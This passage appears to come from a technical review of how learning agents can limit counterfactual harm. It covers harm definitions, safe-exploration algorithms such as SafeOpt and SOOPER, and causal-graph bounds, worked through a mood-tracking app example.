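Richens and colleagues define harm by this comparison between what happened and what would have happened. In a structural causal model, the quarrel is part of the noise. One works out which noise values fit the observed outcome, replaces the agent's action with the baseline action, and recalculates the outcome with the same noise. Several noise values may fit, so the harm is an average over them:

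harm = E[max(0, U(outcome under the baseline) − U(outcome under the action))],

where U is how much the person values an outcome. The maximum stops people who benefited from cancelling out people who were harmed.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Per 100 patients:

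| | Mild | Drastic |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Saved by the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 10 |

A mild treatment and a drastic one both raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Of every 100 patients given the mild treatment, the 20 who die would have died anyway. With the drastic one, half of the 20 who die would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.1. An agent that maximises the average outcome has no reason to prefer either treatment.

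Richens and colleagues also apply the definition to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. When they subtract 100 times the expected harm from the score, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a little extra benefit comes with a lot of extra harm. A lower dose can avoid 90% of the harm while giving up only 2% of the effect.

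These calculations rely on a known causal model. Nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, so even a perfect randomised trial gives only the recovery rate in each group. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, discuss how such data can place bounds on counterfactual harm without settling its value. When the outcome is simply recovery or death, the definition implies that the harm lies between

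max(0, P(recover untreated) − P(recover treated))

and

min(P(recover untreated), P(die treated)).

For both treatments this gives a range from 0 to 0.2. Likewise, the agent's coin tosses can show that exercise improves mood on average, but not on how many days it made mood worse than it would have been without exercise.

*What's the Harm?* (2022) points out that a change with an average effect of zero may still hurt a sizeable group. A per-step limit on the expected outcome therefore can't protect every individual, and Moradipari and colleagues go too far when they write that such a limit keeps experiments from harming any single patient.

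Measuring more about people can narrow the bounds. Suppose half the patients carry a gene, and without treatment all carriers recover and everyone else dies. If treatment saves all the non-carriers but only 60% of carriers recover with it, the overall recovery rates are still 50% and 80%. But the treatment must have killed 40% of the carriers, so the harm is exactly 0.2.

### What it takes to estimate a harm rate

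In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) apply this idea to agents that make a series of decisions. They define the harm rate as the probability that an action leaves someone worse off than a reference action would have. The agent subtracts β times this rate from each outcome, then learns the policy with the highest total score.

To estimate the rate at all, Li and colleagues assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, which a mood diary can't promise. They also have to choose the correlation ρ between a person's outcomes under the two actions, because no data can reveal it. In the version of their formula that uses bell curves, the harm rate is

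Φ((mean under the reference − mean under the action) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two outcomes. For example, if the action raises average mood from 50 to 52 and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, the results are:

| Assumed correlation | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 8% |
| 1 | 0% |

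The same data are therefore consistent with almost any harm rate from zero to nearly half. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of correlations. A cautious deployer would use the least favourable one, but a strict limit on the harm rate could then rule out even harmless actions. At a correlation of zero, an action with the same distribution of outcomes as the reference has a harm rate of 50%.

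Their theorem bounds excess harm, the difference in accumulated harm rate between the policy the agent learns and the best policy under the penalised score. The bound shrinks as the regret bound shrinks, and it is tighter when the best and second-best actions are nearly tied in few situations. But the theorem does not limit the harm done by the best penalised policy itself, which may be large if β is small. Li and colleagues also describe a version that limits total harm directly, and show that a suitable β gives the same policy.

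In a test on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, with β = 5 and an assumed correlation of zero, the method reduced the estimated harm rate from 26.8% to 8.1%. It also reduced the average outcome by about 16%, from 6.06 to 5.11.

### Harm per day and harm per experiment

A limit of 5% can refer to the probability that the agent acts and causes harm, or to the probability of harm given that it acts. Suppose the agent intervenes on 100 of 1,000 days and does harm on 50 of them. It acts and causes harm on 5% of all days, but half of its interventions are harmful. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, give the general relation for a system that accepts some predictions and rejects others. In terms of actions, it is

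P(harm | act) = P(act and harm) / P(act).

A limit on harm per opportunity to act is easy to confuse with a limit on harm per action taken. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for AI agents that operate phones. Its formula limits harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, but the paper explains a 1% setting as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The difference is small in one of the paper's tests, where the agent carried out about 90% of its proposals, so 2.4% of proposals corresponds to 2.7% of executed actions. For an agent that intervenes every fourth day, like Reiser's in most simulations, a limit of harm on 5% of days would allow harm in 20% of its interventions.

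An agent can meet a daily limit on harm by experimenting less often, without making any experiment safer. So a person about to follow its advice needs a limit per experiment. *CASEL* (2026) sets one for AI agents that use software tools, but warns that it applies to the executed actions as a whole, and that some subset of them may be much more dangerous. An agent could therefore meet the limit even if most of its advice to go running did harm. A limit per experiment also doesn't restrict the number of experiments, so the deployer needs to limit total harm as well.

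### Harm that the outcome variable misses

All these calculations cover only the outcomes someone has chosen to include. In the aripiprazole example, the only outcome is symptom severity, so a patient whose symptoms improve but who suffers serious side effects counts as unharmed. Li and colleagues mention research in which cancer surgery failed to improve survival and reduced many patients' quality of life. An agent that recorded only survival would miss the reduction in quality of life.

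A mood app can make the same mistake. Daily running may cheer someone up for months while it damages a knee, and no analysis of the mood scores will reveal the damage before it starts to hurt. The deployer could add knee pain to the diary and combine it with mood in one score, but then a good enough mood would offset an injury. A separate limit for each outcome prevents this. Moradipari and colleagues extend their method to a limit on something other than the reward, as long as the agent gets a measurement of it after each action.

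Effects on other people are harder to include. Richens and colleagues measure harm to a single user, and Li and colleagues assume that individuals are independent. Suppose the app's suggestions lead someone to run every evening, and their partner may then have to put the children to bed alone. If the runner's mood improves while the partner's gets worse, every formula above gives a harm of zero. To count the harm to the partner, the deployer would have to collect data from someone who didn't sign up for the app.

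## How safe-exploration methods keep an agent within a limit

A harm limit is useful only if the agent has a rule for staying within it while it still knows little about its actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, have built many such rules, mostly without causal models. Under nearly all of them, the agent computes a range of plausible outcomes for each action. It uses the top of the range to decide which action is worth trying and the bottom to decide whether that action is allowed. Reiser's agent uses the top of the range but doesn't use the bottom to rule actions out.

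*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) explains that the agent must start with at least one action it knows to be safe, and that the outcome of one action must carry some information about the outcomes of others. Without a known safe action, the agent may break the limit on its first step, and without information about untried actions, it can only find out whether one is safe by taking it. The methods below differ mainly in whether they get that information from a straight line, a smooth curve, or a model of how the system changes over time.

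### Checking the worst case against a baseline

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one action from a list and sees only that action's reward. In the linear version, each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features. The agent doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for every action, so it learns something about the other actions each time it tries one.

Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, add a cumulative harm limit to this problem. In each round, their agent does the following:

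1. It computes a confidence set, which contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ in all rounds at once.
2. It finds the action with the highest reward under any weights in the set.
3. It adds up the expected rewards of all rounds so far, plus this action, under the least favourable weights in the set. Rounds at the baseline count at their known value.
4. If the total is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action.

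Suppose a person's mood averages 50 under their usual routine, α is 10%, and the app can recommend a run of up to ten kilometres. Each kilometre changes expected mood by a fixed amount, which the agent estimates is between −1.8 and +3 points. A ten-kilometre run could raise expected mood to 80, the highest of any option, but in the worst case would lower it to 32.

| Day | Worst-case total if the person runs today | Minimum | Decision |
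|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 45 | Usual routine |
| 2 | 50 + 32 = 82 | 90 | Usual routine |
| 3 | 100 + 32 = 132 | 135 | Usual routine |
| 4 | 150 + 32 = 182 | 180 | Run |

Suppose the result of the first run narrows the range to between −1 and +2.5 points per kilometre. The worst case is now 40 for both the run on day 4 and a new one. On day 5 the total is therefore 150 + 40 + 40 = 230, which is above the minimum of 225, so the agent may recommend another run immediately. With the old range it would have had to wait until day 8.

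The example also shows a weakness in choosing an action before checking its safety. The agent considers only its preferred action and the baseline, so it learns nothing for three days and then recommends the longest run available. A two-kilometre run, with a worst case of 46.4, would have passed the check on day 1. Khezeli and Bitar's agent explores close to the baseline instead, which seems a much better way to treat a person. Under their per-step limit with a permitted loss of five points, runs of up to 2.8 km would be allowed from the start, and a ten-kilometre run only once the worst case had risen to −0.5 points per kilometre.

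Kazerouni and colleagues prove that their agent keeps to the limit in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. They also prove that caution adds only a fixed amount to its total regret, however long it runs. In the earlier method of Wu and colleagues, the added regret grew with time. But the fixed amount can be large. With two features, a baseline halfway up the reward scale, α = 10% and modest values for the other constants, their formula gives an upper bound of about a million rounds at the baseline. An actual agent would probably need far fewer, as in the example, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

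### Expanding a safe set

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in 2015. Unlike the linear method, it can represent effects that change direction. Its limit applies at each step, so the expected outcome f(x) must stay at or above a threshold h for every value x the agent tries.

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its kernel function specifies how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The model uses the measurements so far to calculate a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measured points and larger elsewhere. The agent uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β sets how cautious the agent is.

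*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full procedure. The lower and upper ends of the interval are ℓ(x) and u(x), and L is the Lipschitz constant, the most that f can change per unit of x.

1. The agent starts with a set S of values that it knows to be safe.
2. It adds a value x′ to S if some x already in S satisfies ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Within S, it marks every value that could still be the best one, and every value where a good result could enlarge S.
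4. It tries the marked value with the widest interval, updates the model and repeats from step 2.

Suppose x is minutes of exercise a day, the threshold is a mood of 45, and one extra minute can change expected mood by at most half a point. The person already exercises for five minutes a day without trouble.

| Tried | Interval for expected mood | Distance it covers, (ℓ − 45) / 0.5 | Permitted up to |
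|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50 to 56 | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 51 to 57 | 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 27 minutes | 46 to 52 | 2 minutes | 29 minutes |
| About 27 minutes, several more times | 48 to 50 | 6 minutes | 33 minutes |

After the first trial the agent may choose anything up to 15 minutes, and it picks 15 because that is the permitted value furthest from any measurement. The steps get shorter as the person's expected mood approaches the threshold. If expected mood falls below 45 at 35 minutes but recovers to 60 at 90 minutes, the agent will never discover the recovery, because it would first have to cross the dip. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best value the agent can reach by safe steps.

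Turchetta and colleagues point out that SafeOpt also wastes trials by testing the edge of the safe set even when the best value is clearly in the middle. Their method, GoOSE, works as an add-on to any algorithm that ignores safety. When that algorithm proposes an action, the agent takes it if GoOSE can already certify it as safe. If not, the agent tries certified actions that are informative about the proposal until GoOSE either certifies the proposal or drops it. In principle, Reiser's agent could supply the proposals, and the person would then face experiments at the edge of the safe range only when there was something to gain from them.

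### Falling back on a safe policy

SafeOpt treats every trial as separate, but a hard run today may ruin tomorrow's sleep. Reinforcement learning handles such delayed effects with states, which describe the current situation, and policies, which specify what to do in each state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, an algorithm for an agent that has a cautious policy to fall back on. This policy may come from a simulator or old data, and it needn't be very good.

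The agent has a budget d for the total cost of an episode, meaning one run from start to reset. Before each action it computes

Φ = cost so far + γ^t · Q(state, action),

where t is the current step and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later costs less weight. (The cost so far is discounted in the same way.) Q is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action now and following the cautious policy from then on. To make it pessimistic, the algorithm adds a penalty at each predicted step, in proportion to how uncertain its model is there. If Φ is below d, the agent takes its own action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

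For example, an agent might count each point by which mood falls below 45 as a cost, with a budget of 20 points a week and no discounting. By Thursday the person has accumulated 8 points. The model predicts that a hard run would add 5 points and that returning to the usual routine afterwards would add 2 more by Sunday. The uncertainty penalty adds another 4, which brings the total to 19, so the agent may recommend the run. If the person had already accumulated 10 points, the total would be 21 and the agent would recommend the usual routine.

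The agent plans optimistically by practising in its own learned model, with a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. Each simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. This teaches the agent to avoid triggering the cautious policy when it can do better safely.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The agent's total regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average regret shrinks. The theorems assume that:

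- random disturbances follow a bell curve and are independent of each other;
- the system's dynamics, rewards and costs are smooth, with Lipschitz constants that the designer knows;
- the dynamics have a bounded norm (a measure of complexity explained below), and the designer knows the bound;
- the cautious policy meets the budget under every model that the agent initially considers possible, and from any state it costs no more than the best safe policy would;
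- the model's intervals contain the true dynamics.

The condition on the cautious policy is hard to meet because it has to hold in states that the agent's own experiments have produced. For example, going back to the usual routine may be harmless for a rested person but not for someone who has trained hard for three weeks.

SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning in five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those used for training. It performed at least as well as any of the three rival algorithms that also did so. The team then tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward over five repetitions while staying within the limit.

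These results support the method more than the theorem. The working version estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the coverage of those estimates is unproven. The limit also applies to expected cost, which Wendl and colleagues generally measured as an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could have exceeded the budget. They list two features as open problems, namely limits that hold with high probability in particular states and learning without resets. A mood app would need both, because its user can't be returned to a starting state.

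Pessimism can also stop an agent from finding a safe solution. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small maze in which a short path to the goal occasionally carries a very high cost and a longer path has a fixed, acceptable one. A cautious agent overestimated the cost of the long path and took neither. The paper's proposed agent, which explores with optimistic estimates of both cost and reward, found the long path. But an agent that is optimistic about cost will sometimes try things that turn out to be harmful, so this method is better suited to simulators than to experiments on people.

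### Certifying states by smoothness

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a simpler estimate, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict where each move will take it but not which ground is safe. As in SafeOpt, a location counts as safe if a known safe location is close enough and has a large enough margin. The rover must also be able to reach the new location through safe ones and get back. SafeOpt doesn't require this because it assumes the agent can jump from any input to any other.

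The error bar on each estimate consists of a noise term, which shrinks with more measurements, and a fixed term equal to the Lipschitz constant L times the radius over which the algorithm averages. The method therefore needs a Lipschitz constant, some safe starting locations and a noise level, but no bound on a norm.

On real Martian terrain data, the rover using this method entered no unsafe locations, while the rover using a Gaussian-process method entered one. The paper also reports that this method certified 1,979 locations as safe, compared with 674 for the Gaussian-process method. But the 40-by-40 grid it describes has only 1,600 locations, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct locations, and the threefold advantage needs checking. The speed advantage is clearer, since the exploration phase took 0.79 seconds with this method and 10.73 seconds with the Gaussian-process method.

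### The bound that nobody can supply

SafeOpt's safety depends on its intervals being wide enough, and their width depends on β. In the version with a valid proof, β is the norm of f plus a term for noise. The norm measures how complicated f is relative to the chosen kernel, so a curve that bends sharply has a larger norm than a gentle one. The designer has to supply an upper bound on the norm before the first experiment.

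Fiedler and colleagues object that practitioners have no way to derive this bound. A doctor or an engineer might be able to say that ten extra minutes of exercise never lower mood by more than five points, but they can't tell from experience whether the norm is 3 or 30. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations avoided the problem by setting β to a convenient constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the proof.

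To find out whether this matters in practice, they generated a random function with a norm of 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each of three choices of β:

| How the designer sets β | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant, β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Formula with a wrong norm, 2.5 | 1,338 |

The designer had set the tolerated failure probability in the formula at 1%, or 100 runs. Underestimating the norm by a factor of four produced more than 13 times that many failures. These counts come from a single function, and the damage varies greatly between functions. In a separate test on 100 functions, intervals with β = 2 missed part of the true curve in 27% of data sets on average, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions.

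Setting the bound very high makes the intervals so wide that the agent can't certify anything new. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently ensure safety in practice while they depend on this bound. The objection also applies to SOOPER's theorem, which assumes a known norm bound for the dynamics.

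One response is to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate a thousand random functions that fit the measurements so far and use one of the larger norms among them as the bound. In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low for two, well within the failure rate they allowed. But the guarantee assumes that the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the generated ones, which they acknowledge amounts to a prior belief about the function. The designer must therefore guess a distribution instead of a number, though later measurements can refine the distribution.

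*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) avoids that assumption. The smoothest curve through a finite set of points never has a larger norm than the true function, so its norm is generally an underestimate. The paper's method measures the function at more and more points, tracks how quickly this underestimate rises, and extrapolates to its final value. This works if the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. It also needs noise-free measurements and safe access to the function, so it can help with a simulator but not with a person whose safe range is still unknown.

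The alternative is to drop the norm. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, which keeps SafeOpt's search but certifies new values using only a Lipschitz constant L and a maximum noise E. After observing an outcome y at x, the agent adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L · |x − x′| ≥ h.

If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, and β can take any value because it affects only the search. The method suits a machine with accurate sensors, but luck can easily move a person's mood by 30 points in a day. With E = 30 and a threshold of 45, the agent could add a new value only after a day with a mood above 75. Averaging over many days wouldn't help, since E is a worst case for every day.

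Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether the Lipschitz constant is easier to obtain. Murali and colleagues call it more intuitive to estimate from data, while Tokmak and colleagues consider the two problems similarly hard. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, says that finding an upper bound on it isn't trivial. Fiedler and colleagues point out that estimating it takes trials, which must themselves be safe, and would instead derive it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. A mood app has neither, and a slope estimated from the diary could be badly wrong because it describes days on which the person chose the value themselves.

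Researchers have had more success relaxing other assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), for instance, allows many kinds of noise but still assumes the norm is known.

### What a causal model adds

None of these methods identifies which variables cause which, so they have different requirements from Reiser's agent and can predict different things.

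| Method | Uncertain about | Needs at the start | Guarantees, if its assumptions hold | Can predict an untried intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative linear bandit | Weights of a linear reward | Features, baseline reward, bounds on weights and noise | Total expected reward stays close to the baseline's | Yes, if the action has the same features |
| SafeOpt | The shape of one curve | A safe value, kernel, norm bound, Lipschitz constant | Expected outcome stays above the threshold in every trial | Only near values already tried |
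| SOOPER | How actions change the state | A safe policy, norm bound, Lipschitz constants | Expected cost stays within the budget in every episode | Where its model is accurate |
| Murali and colleagues' method | Safety and reward of each state | Safe states, effects of moves, Lipschitz constant | Every visited state is safe | Only near states already visited |
| Reiser's agent | Which variables affect which | Past records, permitted variables | Nothing about harm | Yes, for any permitted variable, if the model is right |

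The last column shows the main argument for a causal model. Suppose an app has experimented with exercise and is considering an earlier bedtime for the first time. SafeOpt can compare 20 minutes of exercise with 25, but it has no natural measure of distance between exercise and bedtime, so it learns nothing about bedtime from the earlier trials. A causal agent may already have a forecast, because it can combine the effect of bedtime on sleep with the effect of sleep on mood.

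The causal agent can also use records from before it started, which are dangerous to use with the other methods. In the earlier drinking example, the diary made drinking appear to raise mood when drinking actually lowered it. If a designer entered those diary days into SafeOpt as though they were experiments, its confidence intervals would narrow around the wrong effect as more days were added. The agent would then certify harmful amounts of drinking as safe, even if the norm bound and the Lipschitz constant were both correct.

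A few researchers have combined causal graphs with limits. Aglietti, Malek and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization*, look for the intervention that most improves a target while keeping other variables within limits. They first use the graph to reduce the number of interventions to consider. According to a recent survey, *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the limits take the form

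E[C | do(X = x)] ≥ λ,

where C is the variable to protect and λ its minimum. This is a limit on the effect of setting X, which is what an experimenter needs. If the agent could improve the target by changing certain variables but couldn't keep C above λ while doing so, the method leaves those variables out.

Aglietti and colleagues assume that the designer knows the causal graph. Their algorithm may also break the limits while it searches, since they report the percentage of interventions that stayed within them. An agent in Reiser's position is uncertain about the graph and needs every experiment to be acceptable.

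### Whether the graph is worth learning

*Graph Learning is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) shows that an agent can have lower regret if it ignores the causal graph and simply looks for good actions. The agent in the paper can set several variables at once and doesn't know which ones directly affect the reward. In some systems, the actions that would reveal the direct causes are all different from the actions that bring high rewards, so each round spent on learning the causes brings a poor reward. The paper proves that in such systems, an agent whose probability of misidentifying the causes falls as fast as exp(−T) over T rounds must have regret that grows in proportion to T.

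Their own algorithm picks a random sample of the actions and runs a standard bandit method on it. In simulations with eight variables, one direct cause and 10,000 rounds, versions of this algorithm had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that first identified the cause. The theory covers the worst case, with no hidden variables and no assumptions about the form of the equations. The comparison could give a different result under linear equations like Reiser's, or with hidden common causes.

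The result doesn't carry over directly to limiting harm, because harm is measured against the baseline rather than the best action. Suppose the baseline gives a mood of 50, the best action 80 and an informative experiment 52. The experiment adds 28 points of regret but harms nobody, so an agent with a harm limit can learn the graph this way. If the experiment gives 30 instead, a per-step limit of five points rules it out. The agent then can't learn the direct causes by experiment, however much regret its designer is prepared to accept.

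Ignoring the graph is also riskier than the regret figures show. When the agent can set three of the eight variables at a time, each to one of three values, there are 1,512 possible actions. The basic algorithm would sample about 37 of them and try each at least once without checking it first. To stay within a harm limit, the agent must forecast an action's harm before trying it for the first time, and it has no basis for that forecast without a graph, shared features or a smoothness assumption.

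A causal agent may not need to know the whole graph to stay within the limit, because an action such as the short walk can be acceptable under every candidate graph.

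## Computing the permitted range from the candidate causal models

To find actions that are acceptable under every candidate graph, the agent has to work out how much each one could cost under each graph, with a margin for estimation error. The calculation below combines three existing parts: a method that estimates an effect once per candidate graph, a rule for merging the resulting intervals, and the per-step limit on expected loss. In the simplest case, where Y changes in a straight line with X, the agent does the following:

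1. For each candidate graph, it finds an adjustment set, meaning the variables it must hold fixed to remove the influence of confounders.
2. It uses the records to compute an interval for θ, the change in expected Y for each unit by which it raises X.
3. It takes l, the lowest lower end of all these intervals, and u, the highest upper end.
4. If higher Y is better and the expected loss may not exceed h, it may

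raise X by at most h / max(0, −l)

lower X by at most h / max(0, u).

Raising X by d changes expected Y by θd, so under the least favourable slope, l, it lowers expected Y by −l · d. Setting this loss equal to h gives the first formula, and the second follows from u in the same way. If l is zero or positive, no candidate model predicts a loss from raising X. The denominator is then zero and the model sets no limit in that direction, so the limit has to come from the range of past data.

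The first two steps come from IDA, the method in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008). IDA estimates the effect of X once for each graph in a Markov equivalence class and uses the lowest and highest estimates as bounds. For the third step, *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) merges the intervals, one per graph, into one that runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound.

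### A confounder or a mediator

Suppose a person records their exercise in hours (X), and their stress (Z) and mood (Y) on scales from 0 to 10. They usually exercise for an hour a day and have done anything from none to two hours. They rate their mood last thing at night, so it can't affect that day's exercise or stress. The records show that:

- with stress held fixed, each extra hour of exercise goes with 0.4 points more mood;
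- with exercise held fixed, each extra point of stress goes with one point less mood;
- each extra hour of exercise goes with 0.9 points more stress.

Stress may be a confounder, if the person goes running because they are stressed, or a mediator, if fitting in a workout makes the day more stressful. If there are no hidden common causes, these are the only two candidate graphs that link all three variables, and both fit the records equally well.

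If stress is a confounder, the agent should hold it fixed, and the effect of exercise is 0.4. If stress is a mediator, the agent should let it vary, and the total effect is 0.4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5, which a regression of mood on exercise alone would also give. Exercise therefore improves mood under the first graph but worsens it under the second.

Let each interval be the estimate plus or minus 0.1, and let h be 0.3 points of mood. The confounder graph gives 0.3 to 0.5 and the mediator graph gives −0.6 to −0.4, so the lowest value is l = −0.6 and the highest is u = 0.5. Exercise may therefore rise by at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 hours or fall by at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 hours.

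| What the agent knows | l | u | May rise by | May fall by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both graphs possible | −0.6 | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Both graphs possible, unlimited records | −0.5 | 0.4 | 36 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Mediator graph ruled out | 0.3 | 0.5 | 60 minutes (past data) | 36 minutes |
| Confounder graph ruled out | −0.6 | −0.4 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes (past data) |

Unlimited records would add only six minutes to the permitted rise, because they would narrow the intervals without showing which graph is correct. An experiment can widen the range much more by ruling out a graph. Suppose the agent varies exercise at random within the first row's range until the results put θ between −0.2 and 0.9. The mediator graph's whole interval lies below −0.2, so the agent drops that graph, and the model no longer limits the rise. The permitted fall stays at 36 minutes because the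 confounder graph predicts a loss from exercising less.

Mohsin and colleagues use their merged interval to choose an action, and they abstain if it includes zero. Their rule would abstain here, since −0.6 to 0.5 includes zero. Abstaining is sensible for a final decision, but an agent that never experimented would stay undecided however many records it collected. The permitted range lets the agent run small experiments while the sign of the effect is still unknown.

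An agent could instead pick the most likely graph and treat it as certain. Strieder (2021) warns in *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models* that this makes intervals far too optimistic. In the example, an agent that settled on the confounder graph would see no danger in a second hour of exercise. But if stress were a mediator, that hour would lower mood by half a point, well above the limit.

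The formula measures both distances from the baseline. On a day when the person has flu and would have done nothing, a fixed target of 1.5 hours could therefore cause an expected loss of up to 0.9 points, which would break the limit. Asking for half an hour more than the person had planned avoids this, provided the person has a plan and the agent knows it.

If the effect is nonlinear, the agent can compute a lower bound on E[Y | do(X = x)] for each graph and each value x, and permit x only if every graph's bound is at least the baseline minus h. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) describes how to bound effects over a chosen set of plausible graphs without assuming linearity.

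### Why the number of graphs needs no correction

The agent computes one confidence interval for each candidate graph. It doesn't need to widen these intervals, as statisticians often do when they compute many at once, provided the true graph is one of the candidates. This holds even though several of the intervals may well be wrong if there are 100 of them, each with 95% confidence.

Let [l\*, u\*] be the interval computed under the true graph, and suppose it contains the true effect θ with probability at least 1 − α.

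1. Since l is the lowest lower end and u the highest upper end, l ≤ l\* and u\* ≤ u.
2. Whenever the true graph's interval contains θ, it follows that l ≤ θ ≤ u.
3. A permitted rise of d then costs −θd ≤ −l · d ≤ h, and a permitted fall of s costs θs ≤ u · s ≤ h.
4. The expected loss can therefore exceed h only if the true graph's interval misses θ, which happens with probability at most α.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of graphs. Even if the other 99 intervals are completely wrong, they can only make the permitted range smaller. The standard correction for 100 intervals would make each about 1.8 times as wide without improving safety. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), which uses the worst-case rule to check the actions of AI agents, points out that a correction would be necessary if a single graph were enough to permit an action.

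Other errors do add up. If the agent learns its list of graphs from data, it may leave out the true one. For 95% confidence overall, *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (2023) allows a 2.5% chance of missing the true causal order and a 2.5% chance of missing the effect, then takes the union of the intervals. An experiment can also wrongly rule out the true graph. In the exercise example, if the experiment's interval and the true graph's interval each miss θ at most 5% of the time, the chance of exceeding the limit after dropping a graph is at most 10%.

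The agent also has to correct for the number of variables it chooses from. If it computes ranges for four variables and then experiments on whichever looks best, it may pick one because its interval is wrong. To keep the total risk at 5%, each of the four would need a 98.75% confidence interval. Mohsin and colleagues make the same point about any target chosen after looking at the data. They also stress that none of this helps if the true graph is missing from the list, which was usually the case when they learned the list from data.

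### Keeping the calculation manageable

An agent can't go through every possible graph one by one, because a dozen variables are enough to produce more than 10²⁶ of them. *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (2023) mentions a case with that many.

To estimate the effect of X, the agent only needs to know X's direct causes in each candidate graph. *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains that these always form a valid adjustment set when there are no hidden variables. Two graphs that give X the same direct causes therefore give the same estimate, even if they differ elsewhere. In the example, exercise has one direct cause, stress, in the confounder graph and none in the mediator graph. If exercise had undirected links to five variables, the agent would have at most 2⁵ = 32 sets of direct causes to try, with one regression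 for each.

IDA can shorten the list further by dropping any set that would create a new collider at X. This shortcut doesn't count how many graphs share each set of direct causes. An average over graphs would need those counts, but the worst-case rule doesn't, because it depends only on the lowest and highest values.

The range is harder to compute when the agent changes several variables at once. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends IDA to this case, requiring that the direct causes assigned to these variables can all occur together in at least one graph. Without this requirement, the agent could assume both that exercise causes stress and that stress causes exercise, and restrict its experiments because of a graph that can't exist.

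Assumptions about the noise can also remove graphs from the list. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a chain X → Y → W, where the effect of X on W is bc. If the noise follows a bell curve, two other graphs fit the same data, and in both of them X has no effect on W. If none of the noise terms follows a bell curve, only the chain fits. Assuming that all the noise terms have equal variance also singles out the chain, but Ni warns that rescaling a variable can make this assumption false. Stress on a scale from 0 to 10 has no natural unit, so there is no good reason to assume equal variances there.

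Such an assumption affects a harm limit in the same way as an experiment does. An agent that settled on the confounder graph by assumption could double the person's exercise without having tested whether exercise helps.

### What Reiser's agent would need

Reiser's agent already keeps a set of candidate graphs, but it gives each link a single strength and computes no intervals for effect sizes. In the example, it would have only the estimates 0.4 and −0.5, and the formula would permit a rise of 36 minutes whether they came from two weeks of records or ten years. With intervals, the permitted rise would depend on how much data the agent had. If two weeks of records gave an error of ±0.5, l would be −1 and the permitted rise would be 18 minutes.

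The agent's link strengths are also partial correlations, while a harm limit depends on how many points an hour of exercise lowers mood. The agent would therefore have to run a regression for each graph and keep the standard errors.

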